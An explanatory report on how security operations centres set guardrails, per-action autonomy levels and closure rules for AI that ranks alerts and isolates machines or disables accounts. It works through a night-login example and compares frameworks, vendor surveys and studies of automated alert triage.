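# Guardrails and operating principles for security operations centres that use AI to prioritise threats and start responses

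## How a security operations centre uses AI, from alert to response

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. It works from alerts, which are notices from security tools that an event may be part of an attack. Most alerts are harmless, and much of the daily work is finding the few that are not. Many centres divide this work by tier. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which Tier 1 analysts make the first assessment, Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and search for attackers who have not triggered an alert.

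According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, 79 per cent of security operations centres now use some AI in this work. The AI may rank alerts, close them, or even isolate a computer or disable an account before anybody has looked at the case. A bad ranking can cause staff to miss a real attack, and isolating a computer by mistake can stop people from working, so organisations write rules for what the AI may do and how staff must supervise it.

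### One login, from log entry to recovery

Suppose somebody logs in with an accounts clerk's user name and password at 03:12, from a country where the firm has no office. The identity system logs the account, the time, the network address and the fact that the login succeeded. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would class this login as an event, which it defines as anything observable involving computing assets. An incident is something that actually or imminently endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or that breaks or is about to break the law or a security policy. The SOC has to find out whether the login is part of an incident.

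The log line goes first to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which gathers logs from across the organisation and analyses them. According to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), by Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, the platform compares the logs with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules and filters that people have written. One rule might raise an alert when a finance account logs in at night from a country new to that account. The platform can only analyse logs it receives. The directorate gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that check who users are. If the clerk's login had passed through either of the other two, the SIEM would have had nothing to analyse.

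The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the alert matters, how urgent it is and who should handle it. Nelson and colleagues recommend a quick review to verify that an incident has occurred and estimate its severity, then a closer review to rank incidents by scope, likely impact, time pressure and available staff. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival and call risk evaluation and prioritisation "perhaps the most critical decision points" in the process. An incident involving an account that can approve payments would normally rank near the top.

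The investigating analyst then wants to know what the account did after 03:12, and the SIEM may not be enough to show this. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs a small agent program on each computer, which reports to a central server. NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026), a specification from the US programme that certifies commercial security products, sets the minimum data an EDR system must collect, including logins, process starts, the code libraries that processes load and the names of new files. Here the EDR record might show that the clerk's office computer started an unfamiliar script at 03:20, which began listing shared folders. When the clerk answers her phone and says she has been asleep, the centre declares an incident.

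Containment means stopping an attack from spreading. NIAP requires EDR products to let a SOC analyst quarantine an endpoint or a malicious file on it, and end a running process. Somebody also has to disable the affected account and end its open sessions in the identity system. A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) can do all of this in one go by running a playbook, a written or coded sequence of steps for one type of incident. Fast containment has drawbacks even when the attack is real. Nelson and colleagues point out that a team that wants to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly may have to delay the return to normal operations, and that every response strategy involves trade-offs of this kind.

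Recovery returns systems to normal use, with a new password, a rebuilt computer and a check that the attacker changed nothing in the shared folders. This work can itself interrupt the business, so the same guide advises organisations to consider that when choosing a start time.

### Where AI enters

Fixed playbooks are the baseline for judging AI, because centres automated with them first. In the clerk's case, a playbook might end the account's sessions, force a password change and open a ticket if the country is new and the account belongs to finance. An engineer can read every branch before the playbook runs. A playbook can still do harm, since a badly configured SOAR platform may treat regular user behaviour as an incident and isolate a user who has done nothing wrong. But the faulty step is written down, so a person can find it.

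A statistical model that scores events differs only slightly from this. People train it on past activity or past alerts, and it turns the features of a new event (the hour, the country, the clerk's role, the distance from her last login) into a number. Ndichu and colleagues describe the simplest version as a function that takes an alert's features and returns either pass or suppress; other models rank the alerts that remain. Christopher Crowley, an instructor at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, gives a narrower example from network monitoring. A model learns to compress and rebuild the first eight bytes of ordinary DNS traffic, the lookups that turn web names into network addresses. If it rebuilds a new stream with an error above a set threshold, the stream does not look like DNS and the system raises an alert. The model learns what DNS looks like from examples, but a person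 still sets the rule for what happens at a given score.

An assistant is usually a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, connected to the centre's data. For the 03:12 login, it might collect the log lines and the EDR record, write a paragraph saying that the pattern fits a stolen password, and recommend disabling the account. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists both functions: combining alerts, logs and forensic traces into one coherent explanation, and proposing containment in uncertain cases for human responders to review. Unlike a playbook, which always returns the fields specified in it, an assistant selects what to mention and may leave out an important detail. The SANS Institute article also warns that code AI writes for analysts can sound correct when it is wrong, and that an analyst who does not know the subject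 well may be unable to tell. The same is presumably true of incident summaries.

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out using tools. Given the login alert, an agent could search the SIEM for the account's history, identify the script, check every other computer for it, find it on one of them, and then disable the account and isolate both machines. The agent chooses each step based on earlier results, which makes it useful in cases for which nobody has written a playbook. This also removes a playbook's main safeguard, because no engineer can review the steps beforehand. People can instead review the list of tools the agent may use and the permissions for each.

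Products combine these types of system freely. An agent may call a scoring model for a score and run a conventional playbook as one of its tools, so a product's label is a poor guide to how much it can do by itself. Experts also differ somewhat on how much it should do. Crowley thinks AI may draft a playbook but people must hold the authority to start an action, although he expects centres to accept automated action after extensive testing. The Australian Signals Directorate lists running several response playbooks in parallel at machine speed as a benefit of AI, provided that people keep oversight of high-impact decisions. An organisation can resolve much of this difference by setting the autonomy level (how independently the AI may act) separately for each kind of action.

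### Why centres automate

The first pressure on a security operations centre is the volume of alerts. The Ponemon Institute's 2026 survey, as reported in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), found that the average organisation generates 4,330 alerts a day, has seven people to manage them and investigates 37 per cent. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, commissioned the survey. If those seven people did all the investigating in one eight-hour shift, each would handle about 230 alerts and spend roughly two minutes on each. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, another vendor survey, puts the average thorough investigation at about 75 minutes, so Ponemon's respondents almost certainly meant something different by "investigate".

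The average is also misleading because the largest environments raise it. Prophet Security put the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the mean at nearly 1,000. It isn't clear that the totals are growing. In a survey by the vendor Vectra AI, reported by Techzine, the daily count fell from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, though 63 per cent of alerts still went unaddressed. Analysts still seem to have too little time. Even 100 alerts, at 75 minutes each, would take about sixteen analysts a full shift, and 18 per cent of the centres in Prophet's survey have fewer than five. Nearly all of that effort would go on harmless events. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

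Attackers' speed is the second pressure. It is usually measured by breakout time, which IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds* defines as the period between an attacker's first access to a system and the move to other machines on the network. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint protection and used its own data, reported an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. At that average, an attacker who got into the clerk's account at 03:12 would reach a second computer at about 03:41. An analyst who picked up the alert at once and spent 75 minutes on it would finish at 04:27, and containment would come later still if the request then had to wait for a manager's approval.

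Some of the more dramatic figures on attack speed are weaker evidence for automation than they seem. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is too short for any approval queue (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). But *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security) adds that such hand-offs appeared in only 9 per cent of the year's investigations, and that the time is so short because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as signs of a coming second intrusion, which concerns triage at least as much as fast containment.

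Many attackers move slowly. In the same Mandiant data, the median dwell time, which is the time an attacker spends inside before detection, is 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage cases. Responding half an hour sooner does little against an intruder whom the SOC has not noticed for four months. The case for letting AI act without waiting is strongest for fast criminal intrusions that trigger an early alert which a person or system reads in time.

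### Guardrails, operating principles and the two errors

A guardrail is a limit on what the AI may do, preferably enforced by software outside the AI model. An operating principle is a rule for how people use, supervise and change the AI. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both without separating them by name. It advises applying technical controls that keep AI systems from taking high-impact or irreversible actions unchecked, which are guardrails. In the clerk's case, a gateway between the agent and the identity system could reject any command to disable an administrator's account, whatever the model's output. The Directorate also advises verifying AI outputs against evidence before acting, which is an operating principle. Under this principle, the analyst opens the log lines behind the summary before disabling anything.

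The gateway applies its rules consistently at any hour, but an analyst may be less careful at four in the morning than at noon. However, software can only enforce rules that someone has specified, and "read the evidence properly" is hard to specify in a gateway. A centre that lets AI act will need both software controls and analysts' judgement.

Both exist to limit two errors. A false negative is an attack treated as harmless. If the attacker had rented a network address in the clerk's home town and logged in at ten in the morning, a scoring model might have ranked the event low, a filter might have closed it, and the script would have kept running. A false positive is a harmless event treated as an attack. Suppose the clerk was on holiday and had logged in to finish the payroll. If an analyst makes the mistake during triage, it takes a few minutes and perhaps a phone call to correct. If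 an agent makes it and goes straight to containment, the clerk loses access to her account and computer, and the staff may not get paid on time.

For a given model, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but disturbs more innocent people. The centre as a whole may still miss attacks that the model flags, because, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, too many false positives can cause alert fatigue, in which the team misses real incidents or responds to them late. False positives also tend to be noticed sooner than missed attacks. A clerk who cannot log in will complain the same morning, but nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, and the centre may learn of it only when the attacker does something impossible to overlook.

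## Setting a level of autonomy for each kind of action

The agent that handled the clerk's 03:12 login searched logs, disabled an account and isolated two computers. A pointless search wastes a few seconds, but wrongly disabling the clerk's account could hold up the payroll. A centre that sets one autonomy level for the whole product must either have an analyst approve every search or let the agent lock people out without approval.

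Lenny Zeltser, a security practitioner, built his *Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) around this problem. His main example is an agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. Reading a mailbox changes nothing, but a wrong deletion may permanently remove a legitimate message. The centre can therefore let the agent read every mailbox freely and still require a person to approve each deletion. Some products already grant separate permissions for different actions. Outlook, for instance, separates permission to send mail from permission to read and edit it.

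Greater capability alone does not justify giving a model more authority. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases the permitted level of autonomy on how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept, regardless of what the agent can do. Survey questions can obscure how permissions differ between actions. *Chapter 3* of a 2026 survey by the security vendor Darktrace asked for a single level for the whole SOC. Of the respondents, 14 per cent said AI could act independently, 70 per cent said it could act with human approval and 13 per cent said it only made recommendations. A centre that lets AI close tickets alone but requires a person to approve every isolation has no obvious answer to choose.

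### Five levels and five classes of action

Zeltser adapted his levels from the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes for self-driving cars. The last column of the table below applies the levels to a phishing message. The limit given for the conditional level is invented.

| Level | What the AI does | What a person does | Removing a phishing message |
|---|---|---|---|
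| L0 Manual | Nothing | All the work | An analyst finds and removes it |
| L1 Advisory | Recommends and drafts | Carries out every action | The AI points it out and an analyst removes it |
| L2 Supervised | Performs the action after approval | Approves each action beforehand | The AI prepares the removal and waits |
| L3 Conditional | Acts within set limits | Handles exceptions and escalations | The AI removes up to 20 copies and refers larger cases to an analyst |
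| L4 Independent | Acts on its own | Audits afterwards | The AI removes every copy and an analyst checks the log later |

His five classes of action are read, write, send, spend and delete. A read only queries data, though broad access can expose sensitive records. A write changes something the AI can change back by itself, such as a ticket's status. A send is a message to anyone outside the team that runs the agent, and nobody can unsend it. A spend commits money, credits or cloud quota, possibly before anyone checks. A delete removes something that people can recover only by restoring a backup or rebuilding it.

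Distinguishing write actions from delete actions takes the most care. Zeltser's test is to list every change the action makes inside the system and ask whether the AI could undo each one there with the authority it already has. If there is any change it couldn't undo, the action is a delete. Isolating a computer is a write, because the AI can reconnect it. Ending a process is a delete, because it erases memory contents that may be the only evidence in an investigation. Quarantining a file is also a delete, because the file can only be restored from a stored copy, which the product discards after a set number of days.

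Zeltser classes a purge as a deletion even when a good quarantine backs it up, because the quarantine may be misconfigured or expired when somebody needs it. The safeguard can still justify a higher level of autonomy. With a recoverable quarantine in place, he would let the phishing agent handle routine removals alone.

An action that belongs to two classes takes the lower of their two autonomy levels. Suppose an agent may close tickets by itself but needs approval to send messages. If closing a ticket automatically emails the employee who reported the problem, the agent needs approval to close it. For a script whose effects nobody can predict, Zeltser advises keeping every class of action it might take at the "supervised" level and having a person inspect each run.

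### From supervised to conditional

When an action moves from advisory to supervised, the AI starts operating the tools, but an analyst still reviews each case and approves the action, such as disabling an account. At the conditional level, people decide in advance which kinds of cases the AI may act on without approval, and the AI judges whether each new case qualifies. Zeltser calls this the biggest jump in authority for that reason. The later move to independent transfers less authority, because the AI already acts alone in ordinary cases.

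With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, argues that most disputes about human oversight are about which of these arrangements people mean. For decisions that cannot wait, it proposes that an accountable person define an envelope in advance, which sets out the actions the AI may take at speed and the limits on them. Zeltser's example of such a permission lets an agent respond to a high-confidence detection by isolating as many as five workstations without asking anyone.

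The wording of the limit matters because a cap per incident does not cap the total. Suppose a faulty update makes that detection fire on the company's own backup program, on 40 laptops. An analyst approving each isolation would probably recognise the program after a few requests. A conditional agent would carry on. If its limit is five workstations per incident, as in one of Zeltser's sample rows, and the SIEM opens a separate incident for each laptop, the agent would take all 40 offline without exceeding its authority. An hourly cap on total isolations would limit the number across all incidents.

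Centres also need to check what a vendor means by a level's name. On Zeltser's scale, "supervised" means that a person approves each action. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses the word for a level at which a person approves a plan and the AI then carries out its steps as a batch. In *Trust, Then Autonomy*, a supervised AI acts within defined boundaries and people review its work later. A contract for "supervised autonomy" could therefore require a person's approval before the AI acts or only a review afterwards, so the buyer should ask when a person must give approval.

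### Calculating a level from trust and risk

Zeltser leaves the choice of level to judgement. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, express it as a formula. They also take five levels from the SAE scale, and they begin with trust, T:

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

E stands for how well the AI explains its output, P for its past performance and U for its uncertainty. The three weights add up to 1. Autonomy, A, then depends on trust, on the complexity of the task, C, and on its risk, R:

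A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Human involvement, H, is whatever remains:

H = 1 − A

All of these quantities range from 0 to 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights for complexity and risk. As an example with invented values, disabling the clerk's account might have complexity 0.4, risk 0.8 and trust 0.5, with both weights at 0.5. The first bracket is then 0.6, so A is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7, and H is 0.3. Mohsin and colleagues assign A values of 0.7 to 0.8 to Level 3, where the AI acts and analysts step in for exceptions. If trust falls to 0.2, A drops to 0.52, which is Level 2, where the AI waits for approval of critical actions.

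A good record should increase an agent's autonomy and a risky task should reduce it, but the formula has serious problems as a rule for setting levels. At full trust, A equals 1 whatever the risk, so a perfectly trusted agent could wipe a server without asking. With no trust, a task with complexity and risk of 0.1 still gets an A of 0.9, which is Level 4. Yet the paper's table requires high trust for blocking a known malicious network address, one of its most routine tasks. The permitted weights can also make A negative. An A of 0.65 falls between two levels, and reversibility affects A only if the centre finds a way to include it in R.

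The framework's link between autonomy levels and human roles is less precise than its arithmetic suggests. It puts people in control at Level 1, on the loop at Levels 2 and 3, and out of the loop at Level 4, where they mainly audit. But an analyst who must approve an action at Level 2 is in the loop by the usual definition. The framework gives its trust thresholds in words, although it gives autonomy in numbers. It pairs high trust with an autonomy of 0.8 to 1.0 for blocking a known malicious address, medium trust with 0.4 to 0.7 for classifying phishing mail with human review, and low trust with 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating a previously unknown exploit.

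Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with a simulated maritime port, whose network they built from 55 virtual machines. In their exercises, four attackers tried to falsify depth readings in the shipping channel, sabotage a conveyor belt for iron ore and disrupt autonomous trains. Ten defenders used CyberAlly, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT models, which worked mostly at Level 2. Mohsin and colleagues report that false positives fell from 70 to 35 per cent, investigation time from three hours to one, and mean time to respond from eight hours to 90 minutes.

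Those gains are large, but they are evidence for a well-trained assistant more than for the framework. The exercises did not run the same incidents at two autonomy levels, and the paper reports no values of A or T from them. An exercise also contains far more real attacks than an ordinary week. Analysts had to reverse some unintended blocks, which did little harm in a simulated port. In the train scenario, CyberAlly isolated industrial controllers, and doing that by mistake at a real port could stop the trains.

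The study therefore doesn't answer the main questions for a working SOC: whether the formula picks levels that lead to fewer wrong actions, whether analysts' trust tracks the AI's real accuracy over months, and whether Level 4 is safe. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments would have to handle older tools, different workflows and uneven data.

### Cost, reversibility and blast radius

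The severity of a mistake is the harm that follows if the action turns out to be wrong. Blast radius is the number and importance of the systems and people that one wrong action can affect. The two often rise together, but not always. Purging one email affects one person, but the harm is serious if the email held the only copy of a signed contract. Blocking a news site for 5,000 employees for ten minutes has a wide blast radius and does very little harm.

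Blast radius also depends on what relies on the machine. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a SOC agent, the agent first tries each containment command on a simulated copy of the network. This is partly to avoid quarantining the only active DNS server, a single machine that computers across the company depend on.

Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, somebody can undo the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats it as the most important criterion. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it depends on the tool and on how practical it is to roll the action back, not on who authorised it. For example, requiring a manager's approval may prevent a bad purge of messages, but it doesn't make deleted messages any easier to recover.

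*SENTINEL-RL* sorts every countermeasure into reversible or irreversible and lets the agent perform only the reversible kind by itself. That is too coarse, because a reversible action can still cause lasting harm. Suppose that at 02:00 an agent wrongly isolates a hospital server that holds laboratory results. The SOC can reconnect it in a minute, but if the night staff assume the system is down for maintenance and nobody rings the SOC until 05:00, doctors will have worked for three hours without results, and a patient may have had the wrong treatment.

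In his summary for SANS, Zeltser says people should approve any action that they cannot undo before the damage spreads. Isolating a laptop may therefore need no approval while isolating a hospital server does, although both are technically the same write operation. The time it takes to notice a mistake matters as much as the time it takes to fix it. In Zeltser's sample row for endpoint isolation, every isolation pages the on-call lead, and the help desk can release a wrongly isolated machine within minutes.

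A centre can also choose actions that are easier to reverse. The agent can disable a firewall rule instead of deleting it, so that an engineer can re-enable it, or block an address temporarily, so that the block expires automatically. Such changes often improve safety more than lowering the agent's autonomy does, because they also help when a person makes the mistake.

If ransomware is encrypting the hospital server, waiting ten minutes for approval may do more harm than taking the server offline for three hours. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there isn't enough time for review, the paper leaves only two options: letting the AI act within preset limits, or not automating the action. The paper also considers whether something independent of the AI can check the result, and whether an attacker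 can influence what the AI reads. That influence matters a lot for phishing, because the attacker wrote the message the AI is examining.

### Levels for six common actions

The table applies these tests to an office-based company with an analyst on duty at all hours. The levels are starting points, and a hospital or a factory would set some of them lower.

| Action | Class | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
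| Searching logs | Read | Independent | A wrong search changes nothing. The remaining risk is exposure of private data, so the agent should see only the logs it needs. |
| Closing a phishing report | Write | Conditional | An analyst can reopen the report, but only after noticing the error. The agent should close only messages that match ones people have already judged harmless, and an analyst should check a sample. |
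| Purging mail | Delete | Supervised | The loss may be permanent. Routine removals can become conditional if they go to a quarantine from which staff have tested recovery. |
| Isolating a laptop | Write | Conditional | One person stops work, and the help desk can reconnect the machine in minutes. Until staff have tested the release, an analyst should approve each isolation. |
| Disabling an administrator's account | Write | Supervised | Re-enabling it is quick, but the owner may be the person who has to repair the damage, and automated jobs that use the account may fail. |
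| Changing a firewall rule | Write or delete | Supervised | One rule can cut off customers or open a path for an attacker. A block on one outside address that expires automatically can be conditional. |

Experts disagree most about isolating a laptop. Zeltser's sample row starts this action at the supervised level and allows the conditional level after three months of accurate isolations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* permits the equivalent of the conditional level for a production machine once the organisation has tested automatic restoration, and requires approval until then. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at Dariel, told IT-Online that a single endpoint can be isolated with little or no approval. Tested restoration seems the best of these conditions, because three months of accurate isolations do not show whether the help desk could have reversed a wrong one.

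Closing a phishing report is riskier than it looks, because a mistake leaves a real attack in somebody's inbox and the employee who reported it now believes it is safe. When the AI reads untrusted content, Zeltser would put any action with serious consequences at the supervised level or lower, or else tighten its limits. The table therefore lets the agent close only exact matches. An agent with more freedom to interpret the message should wait for approval.

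The firewall row combines several operations because people tend to talk about them as one. In his sample rows, Zeltser lets the AI disable rules unused for 90 days but requires an engineer to approve every permanent removal. He also notes that disabling a rule in a laboratory may inconvenience a few engineers, while disabling one in production may affect customers.

All of these levels are based on reasoning rather than experimental evidence. Zeltser describes the values in his sample rows as invented, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no new experiment. A centre should expect to revise its own table after seeing how often its AI is wrong.

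### Do the levels hide too much?

The objection to such scales predates AI agents. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* included a section headed "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful", and in a briefing the Board recommended abandoning the effort to define them. The Board, which advises the US defence department, was writing about drones and other unmanned vehicles. It traced the scales to work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who had meant his levels to describe how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment. Planners had turned them into stages that a whole vehicle should progress through. The Board argued that a mission consists of many functions that run at once and change as it goes on, and that people and computers can divide each one differently.

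A SOC that writes only "isolation: conditional" has set the level too broadly, because that entry covers both a receptionist's laptop and a hospital server, at noon and at three in the morning. It also encourages managers to treat a higher level of autonomy as progress, even where a supervised agent would serve them better.

Much of this objection supports setting levels by action, since the Board itself says that different functions need different arrangements. A centre can also vary the level by asset. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which covers agents that manage cloud software, does this by environment. An agent may change a system automatically in development, must notify people when it does so in staging, where teams rehearse releases, and needs approval in production. It needs approval to delete anything in development or staging, and can't delete anything in production.

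A SOC could divide its assets into ordinary laptops, executives' laptops, servers, and machines that must never go offline without a person's decision. Security staff cannot define the last group alone. Slankamenac says business leaders have to name the processes that must not be interrupted, and those where they would accept perhaps one or two per cent of the AI's actions being mistakes that someone must reverse by hand. If the AI isolated 200 laptops a year, that would mean two to four mistaken isolations.

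Time of day can justify more autonomy or less. At 03:00 most laptops are idle, so isolating one by mistake does little harm, and an approver may take longer to answer. Both are reasons to let the agent act alone. A hospital server is in use all night, and fewer people are around to notice that it is offline, which is a reason to wake somebody before isolating it. Zeltser's sample row for isolation covers nights by naming an on-call incident response lead, who must approve the isolation of any server or of more than five workstations.

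Each added distinction multiplies the number of decisions. Six actions, four groups of assets and two periods of the day make 48 entries, and somebody has to keep them all current. The entries also depend on an accurate list of assets. If the inventory still records a machine as a spare workstation after the hospital has turned it into a server, the agent will apply the workstation level to it. A centre can limit that risk by keeping unlisted and recently changed machines at the supervised level until somebody has classified them.

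The Board also warned that focusing on levels of autonomy draws attention away from the interfaces and tools people need to work with the machine. That criticism still applies, because a centre can label an action "supervised" and yet give the analyst only a one-line summary and ten seconds to decide.

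## Rules for ranking and closing alerts

A wrongly closed alert tends to stay closed because analysts rarely have a reason to look at it again. A low ranking can have the same effect. If analysts never read below the top third of the queue, they won't see an alert about a real attack in the bottom third, even if the AI leaves it open.

### From alert to priority

Security tools usually attach a severity rating to their alerts. Ndichu and colleagues report that SOC researchers consider this rating inadequate for ranking. Scoring models also use the importance of the machine, the privileges and recent behaviour of the account, and threat intelligence (information about addresses, files and methods from other attacks). Some also use analysts' verdicts on similar alerts. The table shows how the accounts clerk's 03:12 login would be scored this way, using invented points.

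| Input | What the system knows | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Night login from a country new to the account | 25 |
| Asset value | The account opens the payment system | 20 |
| Identity | The clerk can approve payments | 20 |
| Threat intelligence | The network address is on no list | 0 |
| Past verdicts | Analysts judged nine of the last ten such alerts harmless | −20 |

The total is 45. Suppose the centre escalates alerts that score 70 or more, closes those under 30 and queues the rest. The login goes into the queue. At 03:20 the unfamiliar script on the clerk's computer sets off a second alert, which scores 35. The system merges the two because they concern the same person, and the combined case scores 80, so it goes straight to an analyst.

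Small changes would have led the system to close the login alert before the script ran. With a weight of −40 for past verdicts, the login would have scored 25, and the system would have closed the alert. It would also have done so if the asset inventory had no entry for the payment system and the software had counted the blank as zero. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that organisations without a usable inventory, identity data or threat intelligence are unlikely to gain much from advanced ranking.

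Some centres merge alerts by default through risk-based alerting, in which points accumulate against a person or machine and analysts see an alert only when the total passes a threshold. Vendors report large falls in alert volume in their product documentation, but Ndichu and colleagues found little peer-reviewed evaluation of the commercial versions.

### Ranking decides what people read

If 300 alerts arrive in a shift and the analysts can read only 100, the other 200 go unread, whatever their scores. Those alerts get no verdict or recorded reason, so they are never counted as mistakes. Ndichu and colleagues define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. A centre can track that rate for each priority band and raise an alert's priority the longer it waits.

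*CORTEX* (2025), a design for triage by several cooperating AI agents, cites the breach at the US retailer Target as a case in which a vendor's tools raised alerts but the organisation was overwhelmed by noise. The ranking method can also favour certain attackers. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a paper on blocking long-running intrusions, points out that tools which rank events by frequency cope badly with attackers who use legitimate system commands. Such a tool may fail to distinguish an intruder using the company's own remote-support software from the help desk.

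### The base rate and the cost of closing

The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real attacks. Take 10,000 alerts, of which 50 are real, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless events. On average it flags 47.5 of the real attacks and 199 of the 9,950 harmless events. Its precision, the share of flagged events that really are attacks, is

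47.5 / (47.5 + 199) = 0.19

About four in five flagged events are therefore harmless, even though the detector classifies 98 per cent of all events correctly. Catching every attack would raise precision only to 20 per cent, while cutting the false-flag rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent. At a base rate of 0.01 per cent, which researchers measured in one large SOC, the original detector's precision would be below half a per cent. Stefan Axelsson formalised this problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and Ndichu and colleagues still consider it a main cause of alert fatigue.

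An AI that closes alerts that look harmless may also close some that are real attacks. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts, 50 of which are real attacks, and the AI closes 8,000 alerts, including eight of the attacks. The vendor could truthfully report an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the share of closed alerts that were attacks, or 16 per cent, the share of attacks that were closed.

Buyers should ask what any quoted error rate is a percentage of. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) separates two error rates for a related task, in which an AI names the attack technique behind an alert. The first is the share of all attack alerts that get a wrong automatic label, and the second is the share of automatic labels that are wrong. If the AI labels 100 of 1,000 attack alerts and gets 40 wrong, the first rate is 4 per cent and the second is 40 per cent.

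Whether a closure is worth the risk depends on costs, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) stresses that a missed attack and a needless investigation do not cost the same. Let c be the cost of reading an alert, L the loss from a missed attack and p the probability that the alert is real. Closing has an expected cost of pL, so it is cheaper than reading only when

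p < c / L

If reading an alert costs £50 and a missed attack costs £100,000 (both figures are invented), the limit on p is one in 2,000. The 8,000 closures above would save £400,000 in reading costs but lose £800,000 to attacks. This calculation somewhat overstates the value of human review, because it assumes that an analyst who reads an alert always recognises the attack. Some alerts should never be closed automatically, because if a missed attack could destroy the company, L is so large that no realistic p is low enough.

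### Two very different results

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a live system at Sophos, which runs security operations for other organisations. The model predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation, and the system closes the alert if the probability is below a threshold. Most of the inputs are based on past decisions, such as the share of similar alerts that analysts investigated over the last one, seven and 30 days, at that customer and across all customers.

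Over six months the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 per cent of them. Using human-reviewed samples of closed alerts, Turcotte and colleagues estimated a false negative rate of 1.36 per cent, or less than one wrong closure per customer per week. In all but two cases the events behind a wrongly closed alert also produced other alerts, which the system handled correctly.

This is good evidence that automatic closure can work, but it has limits. Sophos staff evaluated their own system and measured its agreement with analysts, so an attack that both the model and the analysts dismiss counts as a success. The result also depends on a cautious threshold. In tests on past alerts, which excluded those the live system had already closed, a threshold of 0.5 missed more than a fifth of the alerts that analysts had investigated. Reducing the misses to 1.5 per cent meant closing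 only 34 per cent of the tested alerts.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a large language model that read each alert, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and details about the user and device, then decided whether an analyst should see it. False positives fell from about 33 a day to three, but the model also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included an attack. Of 73 attacks, the number with at least one alert in the queue fell from 39 to between 22 and 27. The test covered 114 alerts over a day and a half, so the exact rates are uncertain, but errors on this scale would rule out letting the model close alerts unsupervised.

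Staff might not notice errors like these. For *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 security professionals, recruited mainly through LinkedIn. Although 84 per cent said AI had successfully filtered or reduced irrelevant alerts, only 19 per cent highly trusted its recommendations. That caution seems sensible, because wrongly closing alerts also shortens the queue.

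### Rules for automatic closure

A centre should list the alert types and assets for which the AI may never close an alert, however high its confidence score. Administrators' accounts, directory servers, backups and payment systems are natural candidates, as is any alert that somebody has switched off a security tool. The list has to stay short, because analysts must review every alert it covers. If it covered half the queue, they would lose much of the time the AI saves them.

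Such a ban does nothing about ranking, since an alert that the AI cannot close may still sit unread in 290th place. Critical systems therefore also need a minimum priority, which ordinary software applies after the model has produced its score:

priority = the higher of the model's score and the system's minimum

With a minimum score of 70 for alerts on the payment system, the clerk's login would have gone to an analyst at 03:12 despite its score of 45. The centre should check how many alerts the minimum promotes each day. If there are more than analysts can read, some alerts on critical systems will go unread and the minimum will no longer protect those systems.

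The AI should escalate an alert when it cannot get the evidence required to close it. A careless summary may say "no malicious activity found" both when the AI searched a computer and found no suspicious script and when it could not reach the EDR server, but only the first result is evidence. The software should record which searches failed and block closure if a required search failed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests AI triage by giving each system one alert and requiring it to query a live SIEM for evidence before closing or escalating the alert.

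Low confidence is also not a good reason to close an alert. Turcotte and colleagues compared their system with DeepCASE, an earlier tool that groups similar sequences of events and gives no score when it is unsure or finds no similar sequence. In each test of 127,152 alerts, DeepCASE left an average of 8,558 unscored. About three-quarters of those (6,389) were malicious, and a centre that closed every unscored alert would have missed them.

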